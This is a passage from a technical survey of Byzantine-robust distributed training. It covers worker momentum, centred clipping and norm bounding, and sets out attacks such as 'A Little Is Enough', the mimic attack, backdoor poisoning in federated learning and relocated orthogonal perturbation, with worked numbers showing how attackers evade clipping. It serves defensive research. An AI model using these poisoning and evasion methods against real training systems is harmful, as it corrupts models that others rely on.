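mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β)(gᵢ,ₜ + βgᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β²gᵢ,ₜ₋₂ + …)

After many rounds the weights add up to 1, and most of the weight is on the last 1/(1 − β) gradients or so. The noise in different rounds is independent, so its variances add after each is multiplied by the square of its weight:

(1 − β)²σ²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)²σ²/(1 − β²) = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β)

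If all workers have the same data, any two honest workers have the same true gradient in each round, so subtracting their running averages cancels it. The honest spread therefore falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), a reduction by a factor of 19 when β = 0.9 and 199 when β = 0.99. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) gives the same variance formula and shows that taking a running average of the running average roughly halves the variance again when β is close to 1.

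The variance falls gradually. Karimireddy and colleagues start each worker's average at its first gradient, which has the full variance σ². With β = 0.99, the variance of the average is still about 14% of σ² after 100 further rounds and takes several hundred to approach its final level of 0.5%.

A consistent attack does not shrink in this way. If a Byzantine worker adds the same vector e to its gradient in every round and otherwise follows the rule, its average contains

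(1 − β)(e + βe + β²e + …) = e

In the earlier example with a million parameters, honest updates were about 10 from their mean and the attacker's was 2.5 from it. With β = 0.99, the honest distance falls to 0.71 while the attacker's stays at 2.5, so the attack is now detectable by distance.

An attacker who knows about the momentum can make its shift smaller to stay hidden. Against the median of 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the earlier attack moved each parameter by 0.25σ. With momentum, the same calculation uses the standard deviation of the running averages, so the attacker can move the median by about 0.057σ when β = 0.9 and 0.018σ when β = 0.99. This shift still pushes in the same direction every round, but much more weakly.

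### How quickly training then converges

With β fixed, an error of order cδ(1 − β)σ² remains however long training lasts. To remove it, β has to approach 1 as the number of rounds grows. But an average over a long history includes gradients from old versions of the model, and these are useful only if the model has not moved far since. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set 1 − β in proportion to the step size γ. Apart from constants and the effects of the first few rounds, their limit on the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is then the sum of two terms:

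- one proportional to 1/(γT), which reflects how far the model has to travel;
- one proportional to γσ²(1/n + cδ), which comes from noise and the aggregator's error.

Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the second. The best balance has γ proportional to 1/√T, which gives

average of E‖∇L(xₜ)‖² ≲ σ√((1/n + δ)/T)

where ≲ leaves out constants, including the aggregator's c. The right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, so the permanent error is gone. The result also holds for non-convex losses such as those of neural networks, although a gradient of zero there need not mean the lowest possible loss.

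Attackers still slow training. With 25 workers, 1/n + δ is 0.04 if all are honest and 0.24 if 5 are Byzantine. If c is about 1, training with the 5 Byzantine workers takes six times as many rounds to reach the same bound. With 1,000 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, 1/n + δ is still 0.201.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, of order T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), for a version that corrects for the age of the gradients. Each worker computes the gradient on its current batch at both the old and new parameters and adds the difference to its running average.

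Larger batches would also reduce the noise, but they would require far more computation. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to T, so each worker would compute on the order of T² gradients in total, compared with about T with momentum. For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 million gradients per worker instead of 10,000, up to constants.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers under four attacks. Most of the attacks involved 5 Byzantine workers, but inner-product manipulation involved 11. Momentum generally improved all five aggregators tested.

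A long history becomes a liability when workers change sides. If an attacker corrupts a worker's running average and then leaves, 37% of the corruption is still there after 100 honest rounds with β = 0.99. Dorfman and colleagues propose a method with a shorter memory, DynaBRO. In each round it draws a number j, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼ and so on. Workers send gradients from batches of 1, 2^(j−1) and 2^j samples, and the server robustly aggregates each batch size separately. If A(k) is the result for batches of k samples, its estimate is

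A(1) + 2^j · (A(2^j) − A(2^(j−1)))

The factor 2^j cancels the probability of drawing j, so on average the differences add up to the result for the largest batch allowed, about T samples. The average number of samples per round, however, grows only with log T. With an extra filter for changes in the middle of a round, DynaBRO nearly matches the convergence rate for fixed attackers as long as the Byzantine set changes in at most about √T rounds, or about 100 of 10,000. Unlike the momentum result, this result requires an absolute limit on the noise in each honest gradient.

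### Momentum at the server

Many training systems already use momentum, but the server applies it after combining the updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses the term "distributed momentum" to distinguish the version that workers apply. The two are equivalent with a plain average but not with a median, because averaging gives the same result whether it is done first over workers or first over rounds.

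In the example with 25 workers, the attack shifts the median of the raw gradients by the same 0.25σ in every round. If the server averages these medians over time, their random variation shrinks but the shift stays at 0.25σ. Server momentum also leaves the method permutation-invariant, so the lower bound still applies.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) independently arrived at worker momentum in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Özfatura and colleagues cite this paper as showing that momentum at the server does not serve the same purpose. El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that worker momentum helps because it reduces the variance-norm ratio, which compares the noise in a gradient with the gradient's length, even though it increases the variance.

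The traditional form of momentum, m = g + βm, shows how both can be true. It omits the factor 1 − β, so it computes a growing sum instead of an average. With β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, the variance rises by a factor of about 5.3, but the squared length of the signal rises by a factor of 100. The ratio of variance to squared signal length therefore falls by a factor of 19, as in the calculation above.

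El Mhamdi and colleagues tested 736 combinations of settings, with two attacks and six defences, and ran each one five times. Worker momentum improved accuracy in every case where an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, and it recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of those cases.

### What momentum cannot average away

Momentum does not remove heterogeneity. If worker i's true gradient always differs from the honest average by the same vector hᵢ, its running average contains hᵢ in full, for the same reason that a Byzantine worker's running average contains e.

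If G² is the average squared length of the hᵢ, two honest workers picked at random, with replacement, are at an average squared distance of

2σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β) + 2G²

When σ² = 1 and G² = 0.1, momentum with β = 0.99 reduces this from 2.2 to about 0.21. No value of β can bring it below 0.2.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, introduce the mimic attack, which exploits these differences. All the Byzantine workers choose one honest worker and copy whatever it sends throughout training. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, the chosen worker's data get 6/25 of the weight in a plain average, instead of the 1/20 they would get among the honest workers alone. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, and momentum does not help, because the attackers can copy the running average as well.

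When all workers had the same kind of data, the attack did little harm, and the plain average, Krum and both medians reached 90–93% accuracy. When each worker had different data, the plain average still reached 93%, but the geometric median reached 79%, the coordinate-wise median 64% and Krum 37%.

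## Clipping around a reference point

The plain average did best under the mimic attack, but it doesn't limit the size of any single worker's update. Norm clipping still averages the updates, but limits how far each one can be from a reference point.

### Clipping to a ball

Let v be the reference point and τ the clipping radius. Clipping a vector z to length τ means

clip_τ(z) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖)

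A vector no longer than τ stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length τ. The server applies this to each update's offset from v and averages the results:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = v + (1/n) · (clip_τ(x₁ − v) + … + clip_τ(xₙ − v))

Clipping moves any update outside the ball of radius τ around v to the nearest point on the ball's surface. One of the n workers can move the result by at most τ/n, and a Byzantine share δ of them can move it by at most δτ, whatever they send.

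Clipping is a compromise between the plain average and the geometric median, because a vector's influence on the result grows with its distance from the reference point v up to the threshold τ and then stays constant. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) relates this to the Huber estimator, one of the first tools of robust statistics. According to the paper, a very large τ gives the plain average and a τ near zero returns v unchanged.

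Each worker's contribution depends only on v, τ and its own update, so the server can handle updates one at a time as they arrive. The work is proportional to n, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates. Karimireddy and colleagues add that a single clipping step is compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones.

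Otsuka and colleagues prove that a rule of the form (1/n)·(f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)), which handles each update separately, cannot be robust without outside information such as v and τ. If all workers are honest and send the same x, a robust rule must output x, so f(x) = x for every x. The rule is then the plain average, which a single attacker can control.

### Where to put the reference

The simplest reference is zero. The server then limits the length of the update itself, and no worker can influence the reference.

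In federated learning, the usual reference point is the global model that the server sent out at the start of the round. Each worker trains its own copy, and the server limits the distance between the trained copy and the original. If the worker sends only the change in its parameters, this is the same as clipping that change around zero.

Centred clipping uses the previous round's aggregate as its reference point, which helps when honest updates are large but change little between rounds. Suppose that the honest values of one parameter lie between 9 and 11 and average 10, and a fifth of the workers are Byzantine. A server that clips around zero needs a radius of τ = 11 to leave every honest value unchanged. The attackers can then send −11, which makes the result 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 11 = 5.8. If the server instead clips around a previous aggregate of 9.5, a radius of 1.5 is enough. The attackers'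 values are then clipped to at least 8, so the result is at least 9.6, and the largest error falls from 4.2 to 0.4.

### Norm bounding in federated learning

Clipping around the global model became known as norm bounding through work on backdoor attacks. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested it against an attacker who tries to replace the whole model. If 30 workers with equal amounts of data take part in a round, the attacker multiplies the intended change by 30 so that it survives averaging, which makes the update unusually long.

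Discarding updates longer than a limit M has no advantage over clipping them to M if the attacker knows M and keeps its updates just within it, as Sun and colleagues assumed. With 30 workers and a limit of 3, the attacker can still make an effective change of 0.1 per round.

Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and the backdoor made the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. One attacker took part in every round. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit had to be close to the honest lengths to work. Adding a little random noise to each parameter made the limit of 5 effective too. The paper gave no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

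Results elsewhere vary with the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping updates to a length of 10 cut a backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, but three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded 60–70% of the time. *RoFL* (2021) points out that honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed limit becomes too loose. The server could adjust the limit to match current update lengths, but some of those lengths come from attackers.

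*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes a backdoor attack that accounts for other users' later updates and succeeds within a tight norm limit. Its designers built it specifically to beat norm bounding, and Krum and median aggregation stop it. They still consider a norm limit necessary against extreme updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues, more optimistically, that simple, low-overhead defences can protect deployed systems from poisoning. With very few attackers, the total shift δM is small even if M is large.

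### One round of centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues introduced centred clipping for untargeted attacks. One round works as follows:

1. The server sets v to the previous round's aggregate. Otsuka and colleagues use zero in the first round.
2. For each worker i, it computes the clipped offset cᵢ = clip_τ(xᵢ − v).
3. It replaces v with v + (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n.
4. It may repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same updates with the new v. By default it does not.
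5. It moves the model using the final v, which is also the next round's reference.

Suppose the model has one parameter, the reference point v is the previous aggregate, 1, and the clipping threshold τ is also 1. Four honest workers send 0.6, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.4, which average 1.4, and a Byzantine worker sends −60. The offsets from v are −0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 1.4 and −61. Clipping changes the last two to 1 and −1. The five offsets then average 0.04, so v moves to 1.04.

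The error of 0.36 has two causes. Clipping the honest 2.4 to 2 lowers the honest average from 1.4 to 1.3. The Byzantine worker, now at 0, pulls the result down from 1.3 to 1.04. The same five values give different results with other choices of v and τ:

| Radius τ | Output with v = 1 | Output with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 10 | −0.68 | −0.88 |
| 1,000 | −10.88 | −10.88 |

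When the clipping threshold τ is small, the output stays close to the reference point v, so its accuracy depends mostly on how good v is. With τ = 1,000, the server clips nothing and returns the plain average.

### How large the radius should be

A large radius lets attackers do more damage, while a small one distorts the honest updates. To balance these two effects, let μ be the expected honest update and let B² bound the expected squared distance between v and μ.

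1. Byzantine workers move the average by at most δτ.
2. Clipping changes an honest update only if its distance d from v exceeds τ. The change is d − τ, which is less than d. Since d/τ is greater than 1, it is also less than d²/τ.
3. If v is independent of the update, the expected value of d² is the update's variance plus the expected squared distance from v to μ, so it is at most ρ² + B². Clipping therefore shifts the honest average by at most about (ρ² + B²)/τ.
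4. The total error is roughly δτ + (ρ² + B²)/τ. The first term rises with τ and the second falls, and the sum is smallest when they are equal, at τ = √((ρ² + B²)/δ).
5. At that radius the error is 2√(δ(ρ² + B²)), or 4δ(ρ² + B²) when squared.

For example, if ρ = B = 1 and δ = 0.1, the best radius is about 4.5 and the estimated error is 0.9. A radius of 1 would raise the estimate to 2.1, and a radius of 45 would raise it to about 4.5. If 1% of the workers were Byzantine, the best radius would be about 14 and the estimated error 0.28. With no attackers, the best radius is infinite, which gives the plain average.

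If B is not much larger than ρ, the squared error is of order δρ², the lowest order that any aggregator can guarantee.

### The proven bounds

The full proof also includes the random variation left in the honest average. Clipping never moves two points farther apart, so it cannot increase an update's variance. At least half of the workers are honest and their updates are independent, so their average has a variance of at most 2ρ²/n. If there is at least one attacker, δ is at least 1/n, so this variance is at most 2δρ².

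Karimireddy and colleagues use the radius

τ² = 16(1 − δ)(ρ² + B²/3)/(√3·δ)

and prove that one step gives

E‖v_new − μ‖² ≤ 8δB² + 22δρ²

In the example with ρ = B = 1 and δ = 0.1, this radius is about 10.5, so an honest update would rarely reach it. The bound on the squared error is 3, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring all the workers and returning v. When B = ρ, the bound is better than the error from returning v only if fewer than one worker in 30 is Byzantine. The bound is useful because it shows how the error scales with δ.

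If the reference is poor, the server can repeat the clipping step on the same updates. For δ ≤ 0.1, independent and identically distributed honest updates and any starting point v₀, the result after L steps satisfies

E‖v_L − x̄‖² ≤ 3(9.7δ)^L · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000δρ²

where x̄ is the average of the honest updates. The first term is what remains of the initial error. It shrinks with every step because 9.7δ is less than 1, although at δ = 0.1 it shrinks by only 3% a step.

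Repetition complicates the proof because v depends on the honest updates after one step. Karimireddy and colleagues get around this by splitting the workers at random. The server runs all but the last step on two thirds of them and the last step on the rest, whose updates have not influenced v. A group of two thirds may contain a Byzantine share of up to 1.5δ. Without independence, the bound on the squared error follows the recursion

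B²_new = 6.45 × 1.5δ × B² + 5ρ²

At δ = 0.1 this levels off at about 154ρ², which accounts for almost all of the constant 4000 after the last step. At δ = 0.01 it levels off at about 5.5ρ², and the same argument gives a constant of a few hundred.

Even so, the guarantee is weak in absolute terms. At δ = 0.1 the error term is 400ρ², while the earlier formula for the geometric median gives about 2.5ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and they regard the split as a technicality that a better analysis could remove. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), which reuses the radius formula, calls centred clipping optimal up to numerical constants.

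The published result also uses more steps than the default in practice, which is one. It uses 100·log(3B²/(δρ²)) steps, or about 800 when B² = 100ρ² and δ = 0.1. The theory supports using one step only if the expected squared distance from v₀ to x̄ is at most ρ².

### What the proof takes for granted

The one-step bound assumes that the reference is near the honest mean and independent of the current honest updates, that those updates are independent and identically distributed, and that the radius matches ρ, B and δ.

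A reference point v that is far from the honest updates is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose all honest updates are identical and lie at distance 10 from v, and the clipping threshold τ is 1. The honest spread is zero, so a robust aggregator would have to return their common value. One clipping step moves v by at most 1, which leaves an error of at least 9. If 10% of the workers are Byzantine and send updates in the opposite direction, v moves only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

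In training, the next round starts from the new v, so v can catch up with the honest updates if they stay where they are. In this example, v gets to within about 0.11 of them after 14 rounds and stays there, because the honest pull of 0.9 × 0.11 then equals the attackers' 0.1. But if the honest updates move away by more than 0.8 a round, v never catches up. Worker momentum helps because, with β = 0.99, the honest running average moves each round by only 1% of its distance from the latest average gradient.

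The same momentum undermines the assumption that the reference point v is independent of the current updates. Each worker's running average is 99% its previous value and 1% a new gradient. Those previous values also went into v, so v and the current updates share most of their noise. This may well be harmless, since it tends to put v closer to the updates, but the one-step proof does not cover it. Splitting the workers does not solve the problem either, because the starting point already contains noise from both groups.

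The assumption of identical distributions fails when workers have different data. Suppose nine honest workers always send 0 and a tenth always sends 10, so the mean is 1. If v = 1 and τ = 2, the nine offsets are −1 and the tenth is clipped from 9 to 2. The average offset is −0.7, so v moves from the correct value to 0.3. Over further rounds it settles at 0.22. The worker with unusual data loses most of its influence even though nobody is attacking. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) proves a version of the multi-step bound for fixed vectors without assuming identical distributions, but the constant rises to 8000 and the radius still has to be "properly chosen".

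That choice requires knowledge the server doesn't have, because the formula for τ contains the honest spread, the error of the reference and the Byzantine share. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* points out that the first two are often unavailable in practice and leaves open how to analyse centred clipping without them. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues changed their definition of a robust aggregator so that it may use δ but must adapt to any ρ, which changes during training. One-step centred clipping does not meet this definition, because its radius depends on ρ.

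A fixed clipping radius τ fails even with a perfect reference. In an example from *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), the honest workers all send 0, the reference v is also 0, and the Byzantine workers, a fraction δ of the total, send τ/2. Every update is within τ of v, so the server clips nothing and returns δτ/2. Repeating the step does not change the result. With τ = 100 and a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the error is 10. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a similar failure occurs in networks without a server, where workers exchange updates with their neighbours.

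*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that a very small radius makes the bias noticeable. Otsuka and colleagues avoid bias by assuming that no honest gradient is longer than a known G. They shorten the previous aggregate to length G if necessary and set τ = 2G, so no honest gradient is clipped. Attackers can then move the aggregate by up to 2δG, however close together the honest gradients become.

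### The original experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues tested centred clipping with one step per round and τ = 100, except in experiments that varied τ. On the imbalanced MNIST data, it exceeded 75% accuracy, while Krum and both medians did not. Their bucketing paper reports a similar result for 20 honest workers with different, imbalanced data. Centred clipping and the plain average both reached 98.8%, compared with 90% for Krum, 83% for the geometric median and 80% for the coordinate-wise median. Under the mimic attack on workers with different data, centred clipping reached 91.5%, just below the plain average.

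These results show that centred clipping can avoid the medians' mistakes, but plain averaging can too. If every gradient in the 2021 MNIST test was within 100 of the reference, the server clipped nothing and centred clipping returned the plain average. The paper does not report how often the server clipped gradients.

In the CIFAR-10 runs with 25 workers, Karimireddy and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with batches of 32 images and repeated each run at least twice. The attackers used "A Little Is Enough", inner-product manipulation, bit-flipping or label-flipping. Centred clipping had the best accuracy in almost every case, and against the first two attacks its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers. The main text lists 5 Byzantine workers for most attacks, but the appendix lists 11 for all of them, and its shift of 1.06 standard deviations for "A Little Is Enough"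 is the correct value for 11. With either number, at least 20% of the workers were Byzantine, twice the limit in the theorem.

The choice of attacks also limits what the comparison shows. When 11 of 25 workers use inner-product manipulation and send −0.1ḡ, where ḡ is the honest average, the plain average only shrinks to (14 − 1.1)ḡ/25 ≈ 0.52ḡ. Training would therefore still make progress without clipping. The comparison did not include a plain average under attack, so it cannot separate the benefit of clipping from the benefit of averaging.

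Momentum also contributed to centred clipping's success. Without it, "A Little Is Enough" reduced accuracy under centred clipping too. According to Karimireddy and colleagues' conference slides, centred clipping with β = 0.99 matched training without attackers on MNIST. Karimireddy and colleagues also reduced the clipping radius τ as momentum increased, multiplying it by 1 − β for running averages, which takes it from 100 to 1 when β = 0.99. The noise falls only by a factor of about 14, so the clipping was roughly seven times tighter relative to the noise than without momentum.

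Another experiment tested clipping more directly. Four of ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 100 million, either in the first round or in round 2,000. With τ = 100, the four together could move the aggregate by at most 40, and centred clipping without momentum withstood the attack. Safeguard, a competing defence that excludes workers based on their past behaviour, included the vectors in the aggregate once before excluding their senders, and training could not recover.

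In their last test, Karimireddy and colleagues checked sensitivity to the settings by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment without momentum for τ = 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and for one, three and five clipping steps. They report that final accuracy was stable across all nine combinations and take this as support for using a single step. This result is hard to reconcile with the drop they found under the "A Little Is Enough" attack without momentum, and later experiments contradict it.

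There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the result extends to other attacks. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the attackers can move the aggregate in one step by at most 0.02 when τ = 0.1 and by at most 200 when τ = 1,000. Accuracy can stay the same despite this ten-thousandfold increase only if the attackers do not use it. The attacks in this test were designed against medians and Krum, and none of them took the position of v into account.

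## How an attacker uses the reference point

Any worker can calculate the reference point v that centred clipping will use in the next round. It is the latest aggregate, which the worker gets by subtracting the new parameters from the old ones and dividing by the step size γ.

A reference-point attack uses this knowledge to place false updates where clipping leaves them intact. Özfatura and colleagues designed such an attack in a 2022 paper, whose journal version appeared in 2024. Earlier attackers placed their updates around the current honest mean, even though the server measures distance from v. The new attack takes this into account, and it also exploits the fact that clipping limits how far an update can be from v but not in which direction.

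### Attacks placed around the honest mean

Let h be the average of the current honest updates. In "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation, the Byzantine workers send h + a, where a is the harmful shift. Relative to the reference point v, this update is

h + a = v + (h − v) + a

If (h − v) + a is longer than the clipping radius τ, the server scales both parts by the same factor so that the total length is τ. The attackers therefore use some of the permitted length on h − v, the move from the previous aggregate to the current honest mean, which helps the server because aggregation is meant to make that move anyway.

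Özfatura and colleagues call this the target reference mismatch. They argue that centred clipping relied on it in earlier tests, which gave "a false sense of security". An attacker can avoid the mismatch by sending v + a. If the length of a is at most τ, the server leaves the update unchanged and the attackers' whole contribution is harmful.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose h is at distance 1 from v, each honest update contains random noise of length 10, τ is 1, and 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine. The model has many parameters, so independent noise vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to h − v.

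1. Each honest update's offset from v consists of a part of length 1 towards h and noise of length 10. Its total length is √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05.
2. The server shortens this offset to length 1, which leaves about 0.1 towards h. The 20 honest workers have 80% of the weight in the average, so together they move it 0.08 towards h.
3. The Byzantine workers all send v + a, where a has length 1 and is at right angles to h − v. The server does not shorten these updates, and together they move the average 0.20 sideways.

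The aggregate therefore moves 2.5 times as far sideways as it does towards the honest mean, although only a fifth of the workers are Byzantine. The honest noise also moves it by about 0.18, but in a new random direction each round, whereas the attackers can keep pushing in the same direction.

Now suppose the attackers add the same shift to the honest mean and send h + a. Their offset from v has length √2 ≈ 1.41, so clipping shrinks a to 0.71 of its length. The attackers then move the average 0.14 sideways and 0.14 towards h. The honest workers move it only 0.08 towards h, so nearly two thirds of the movement towards h comes from the attackers.

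A longer shift also reduces the mismatch:

| What the Byzantine workers send | Movement towards h | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| h + a, with a of length 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| h + a, with a of length 3 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| h + a, with a of length 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| v + a, with a of length 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

An attacker facing only clipping could therefore start from the honest mean and add a very long shift. Earlier attacks kept their shifts short to get past medians and Krum. "A Little Is Enough" shifts each parameter by 0.25 standard deviations when 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, which gives a shift of length 2.5 in this example. After clipping, each attacker still has a sideways shift of 0.93, close to the maximum of 1, so the short shift weakens the attack only slightly when the noise is this large.

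Centring the attack on h instead of v weakens it much more when workers use momentum. If the noise is independent between rounds, β = 0.99 reduces its length from 10 to 0.71. With h still at distance 1 from v, an honest offset has length √(1² + 0.71²) ≈ 1.23, and the honest workers move the average about 0.65 towards h. The shift in "A Little Is Enough" scales with the noise, so it falls from 2.5 to 0.18. The attack's offset from v is then mostly h − v, and the five attackers together move the average 0.20 towards h and only 0.035 sideways. If they send v + a with a of length 1, they move it 0.20 sideways, nearly six times as far. This fits Özfatura and colleagues' finding that, with high momentum, their attack did far more damage to centred clipping than "A Little Is Enough".

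| Momentum β | Length of the honest noise | Honest movement towards h | Sideways movement from v + a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Without momentum, changing the radius τ would not help the server. While τ is small enough to clip the honest updates, honest and malicious updates both move the average in proportion to τ, so the ratio of the two movements stays the same. Once τ is above 10.05, the honest updates move the average by 0.8 however large τ is, but attackers who use the full radius can move it by at least 2, and by more as τ grows.

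### Clipping does not depend on direction

The server shortens an offset according to its length alone. Özfatura and colleagues call this angular invariance. Suppose the reference v is (3, 0), every honest worker also sends (3, 0), τ is 1 and a fifth of the workers are Byzantine. The attackers could send any of these vectors without being shortened:

- (4, 0) makes the aggregate (3.2, 0), a slightly longer step in the right direction.
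- (2, 0) makes it (2.8, 0), which is 7% shorter.
- (3, 1) makes it (3, 0.2), which turns the step by about 4 degrees.

When there are few attackers, pushing directly against the honest update, as inner-product manipulation does, mainly shortens the step. A sideways push adds movement that is not part of the honest update, and this movement accumulates if the attackers repeat the push.

An update that points backwards is also easier to catch if the server checks angles. A sideways offset looks more ordinary, because random noise in a model with many parameters is almost at right angles to the reference.

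Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, measured how clipping changes the direction of an attack. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and a clipping radius of 1. The attackers used "A Little Is Enough" with four sizes of shift, still placed around the honest mean. Similarity here means cosine similarity.

| Shift in standard deviations | Average distance from v before clipping | Angle between the clipped offset and v | Similarity between successive clipped offsets |
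|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 92° | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 88° | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 77° | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 76° | 0.98 |

With the two largest shifts, the average distance was greater than the radius, so the server clipped the attack. The clipped offsets still stayed within 14 degrees of a right angle to v and pointed in almost the same direction from one round to the next. These two shifts also reduced accuracy more than the smaller ones, which the server hardly clipped.

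The distances in this experiment are close to what one would expect if the honest mean was about 0.3 from v, in a direction at right angles to the vector of standard deviations, and that vector had length 1.1. If so, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations was more than five times as long as the helpful part of the offset, so the attacker wasted little of the permitted length. At 0.25 standard deviations, the shift and the helpful part were about equal in length.

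### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

Özfatura and colleagues combine both weaknesses in an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation, or ROP. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. In each round, the attackers do three things:

1. They choose a target, which can be the previous aggregate v, the honest mean h or any point between them.
2. They form a perturbation at right angles to the target. To do this, they take a fixed vector, remove the part that lies along the target and scale the rest to the length they want.
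3. They add the perturbation to v, so that the server measures its distance from the same point.

The attackers can separately choose the target, which determines the direction of the perturbation, and the location, which determines how much of the perturbation remains after clipping. By default, the target is 0.9v + 0.1h and the location is v. The first round has no previous aggregate, so the attackers use h in place of v.

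Suppose v is (2, 0), the target is also v, and the fixed vector is (1, 1). The part of (1, 1) that lies along v is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1). The attackers send (2, 1), which is at distance 1 from v, so the server leaves it unchanged if τ is 1.

The attackers do not need to match the length of the perturbation a to the clipping radius τ. If a has length 1 and τ is at most 1, the server clips v + a, v + 10a and v + 100a to the same point, where v is the reference point. This explains why Özfatura and colleagues found perturbations of length 1, 10 and 100 equally effective against centred clipping.

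An attacker can also change the angle of the perturbation by adding a part that points backwards along the target. This opposes the honest update more directly but makes the attack easier to notice. An update near v may have values in individual parameters that stand out from the current honest ones, and a median or trimmed mean could exclude them. An attacker who knows that the server uses such an aggregator can move the perturbation back to h. Özfatura and colleagues describe their attacker as not knowing the aggregator, but the default location is clearly chosen to work against centred clipping.

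### How the reference becomes poisoned

With centred clipping, the poisoned aggregate becomes the next reference, so the attackers' next push starts from a point they have already moved. Honest updates pull the reference back towards h, but clipping limits that pull.

The worked example shows how large the effect can be without momentum. Suppose that v starts at the honest mean, the honest mean stays where it is, and the attackers push in one fixed direction with the full radius of 1. After the first round, v is 0.20 from h. In the second round, the attackers add another 0.20, while the honest workers pull back by only 0.016, which leaves v at a distance of 0.384. The distance keeps growing until the two forces balance at the g for which

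0.8 × g/√(g² + 10²) = 0.2

This gives g ≈ 2.6. If the server had started each round from h itself, the error would have stayed at 0.20, so reusing the aggregate makes it 13 times as large. The error gets about 90% of the way to 2.6 within 30 rounds.

The same calculation works for any Byzantine share δ below one half and any noise length s. If the server clips all the honest updates, the distance settles at

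g = δs/√(1 − 2δ)

The radius τ does not appear in this formula. A smaller radius slows the drift but does not change the final distance, because it weakens the honest workers' pull as much as the attack. With noise of length 10, that distance is 1.1 when 10% of workers are Byzantine and 8.9 when 40% are.

Momentum limits the feedback by reducing s. With β = 0.99 and τ = 1, the noise has length 0.71, and the honest updates lie within the radius when the forces balance. They therefore pull v back with full strength, 0.8g, and v settles only 0.25 from the honest mean. But the aggregate still contains an error of length 0.25 every round. When the model approaches a minimum and the true gradient becomes shorter than 0.25, the attackers contribute most of each step.

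This calculation simplifies real training by treating the honest mean and the direction of the perturbation as fixed. In real training, the honest mean changes as the model moves, and ROP's perturbation turns with the reference.

### Why the perturbations stay aligned

ROP is consistent over time because the attackers start from the same fixed vector in every round. Being at right angles to the reference v would not be enough to ensure this, because a model with a million parameters has 999,999 mutually perpendicular directions at right angles to v, and a push and its opposite both satisfy the condition.

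How closely two successive perturbations agree depends on the references. Suppose the target is v, the fixed vector has cosine similarity c with the reference in both rounds, and the two references have similarity r with each other. The similarity between the perturbations is then

1 − c²(1 − r)/(1 − c²)

If c is small, the perturbations are almost parallel whatever the angle between the two references. With c = 0.1, the similarity is 0.99 even if the references are at right angles.

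Over time, however, the attack turns the reference towards the fixed vector, which raises c. If c reaches 0.9, references with a similarity r of 0.9 give perturbations with a similarity of only 0.57. If r is 0.99 at the same c, the perturbations have a similarity of 0.96.

Momentum keeps r high because each worker's running average changes slowly, so successive aggregates are alike. Özfatura and colleagues point out that this lets the attackers satisfy both their aims at once: if they stay at right angles to a slowly changing reference, their perturbations also line up over time. Momentum helps the defence by reducing the honest workers' noise, which strengthens their pull, but it also makes the attackers' direction steadier.

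### Honest updates that look like outliers

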